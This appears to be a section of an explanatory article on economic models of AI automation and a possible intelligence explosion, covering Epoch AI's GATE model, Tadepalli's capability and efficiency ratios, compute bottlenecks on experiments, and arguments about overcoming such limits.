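The number of digital workers on a task depends on the computing assigned to it, and the computing needed per worker rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so a task without digital workers can limit total output. Part of the output funds chips and research, which automate further tasks, a feedback loop missing from Restrepo's model.

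*GATE* compares scenarios rather than giving a single forecast. In its simulations, automation raises consumption growth and draws investment into computing, but the timing depends on inputs that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain, above all the computing needed for full automation. Epoch AI warns that the model's dates could be too early because it leaves out shortages of training data, and its growth could be too slow because it leaves out AI's effect on other technology. Investors in the model also spend less when they aren't sure full automation is possible, which delays automation.

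In its main setting, *GATE* assumes that enough computing eventually automates every task, as do the two AGI scenarios of Korinek and Suh. Explosive growth depends on whether all the difficult tasks are eventually automated. Both models assume this, so neither can show whether it happens.

### AI researchers and their experiments

The same question arises within AI research. Some researchers expect the software feedback loop to cause an intelligence explosion even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Tadepalli models this with two kinds of progress, in capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and in efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks).

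Simpler models treat research effort as a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the newer model, human researchers eventually become the bottleneck if AI becomes more efficient but no more capable. Gains in capability alone spread the same chips over more tasks without adding researchers.

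An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to pass a test. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. Tadepalli measures each by a ratio that has to exceed 1:

- **Efficiency:** yearly growth in efficiency ÷ yearly growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to growth of 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year.
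- **Capability:** 3.45. This comes from the growth of METR's time horizons, after removing the part that was due to more computing, and from how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate it. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations.

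Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends heavily on how fast AI gets cheaper, which is disputed. If efficiency grows 7.7-fold a year, the rate implied by a tenfold yearly fall in prices, the first ratio is about 2.4. If it grows only 1.3-fold, as Zhu's market-wide prices imply, the ratio is about 0.3 and no explosion can occur.

One of the studies that Tadepalli uses gives an even lower ratio. It found that algorithms became almost 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger, so much of that progress might not continue if developers had a fixed stock of chips. The scale-independent gain alone would give a ratio of about 0.1, though the study measured the efficiency of training, while the model depends on the efficiency of running AI.

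The capability ratio looks safer, but it depends on whether the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks are representative of research. They may not be, since very long tasks are expensive to build and test. With the lowest value Tadepalli considers for this input, the ratio falls to about 1.4. If human and machine tasks also couldn't substitute for each other at all, the ratio would be about 0.5.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that experiments use, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. AI researchers need chips to run on, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. Suppose a company halves its computing for experiments and gets ten times as much research labour in return. With the formula from the two-input example, research output changes as follows:

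| Elasticity between research labour and experiments | Research output, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 |

If the elasticity is below about 0.52, the lost experiments cancel the whole gain from ten times as much labour, and the company would do better to keep the chips for experiments. Even if the extra labour took no chips away from experiments, it would raise output only 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5.

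Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli reports that their results range from fixed proportions, where extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, to easy substitution. We therefore can't yet tell from the data which row of the table applies. Much depends on whether a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a leading model, because small trials use so little compute that even a large AI workforce could run many of them.

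*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also distinguishes capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how progress responds to its inputs, whereas he derives those responses from a model of tasks. His approach needs more assumptions but can use more historical data. Direct measurements inside AI companies would be valuable because people did nearly all the research in the period the historical data cover.

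### Ways around a bottleneck

People who expect AI to overcome such limits can point out that an elasticity describes how producers have responded to ordinary price changes. If thinking became a thousand times cheaper, producers would have strong reasons to redesign whole industries. A builder short of bricklayers, for example, might switch to factory-made walls that robots can assemble. Restrepo's argument that chips take over every bottleneck relies on the same incentive, since the tasks that hold up growth are the most profitable to automate.

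Unlimited growth may not require full automation. Thompson and colleagues partly agree with Restrepo, accepting that AI needs to do only a set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit. They give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human effort and no machine could fully replace an athlete. Growth can continue without replacing athletes if spectators' demand for them doesn't hold back the rest of the economy.

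Cost is a more practical obstacle. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision that found people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI estimates that language models have been getting cheaper much faster than that. But a factory inspection system also needs cameras, installation and maintenance, and cheaper tokens don't reduce those costs.

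For AI research, the usual reply is that AI researchers would get more out of each experiment. They could catch mistakes before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms already improved language models from 2014 to 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computing would have. AI might also become better than any person at choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model counts this only as a gain in efficiency. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement, which is central to AI 2027's forecast.

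These replies are less convincing for shortages that money and ingenuity can't relieve. More intelligence might improve the design of a five-year drug trial, but researchers still couldn't observe five years of side effects in a week. Raw materials could also limit growth. Korinek and Suh add to their model an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives only a tenth of income. They set the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs at 1, so there is no fixed ceiling on output. Even so, investors eventually stop adding machines because each one earns less than the last. With this input included, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and without new technology the economy eventually stops growing.
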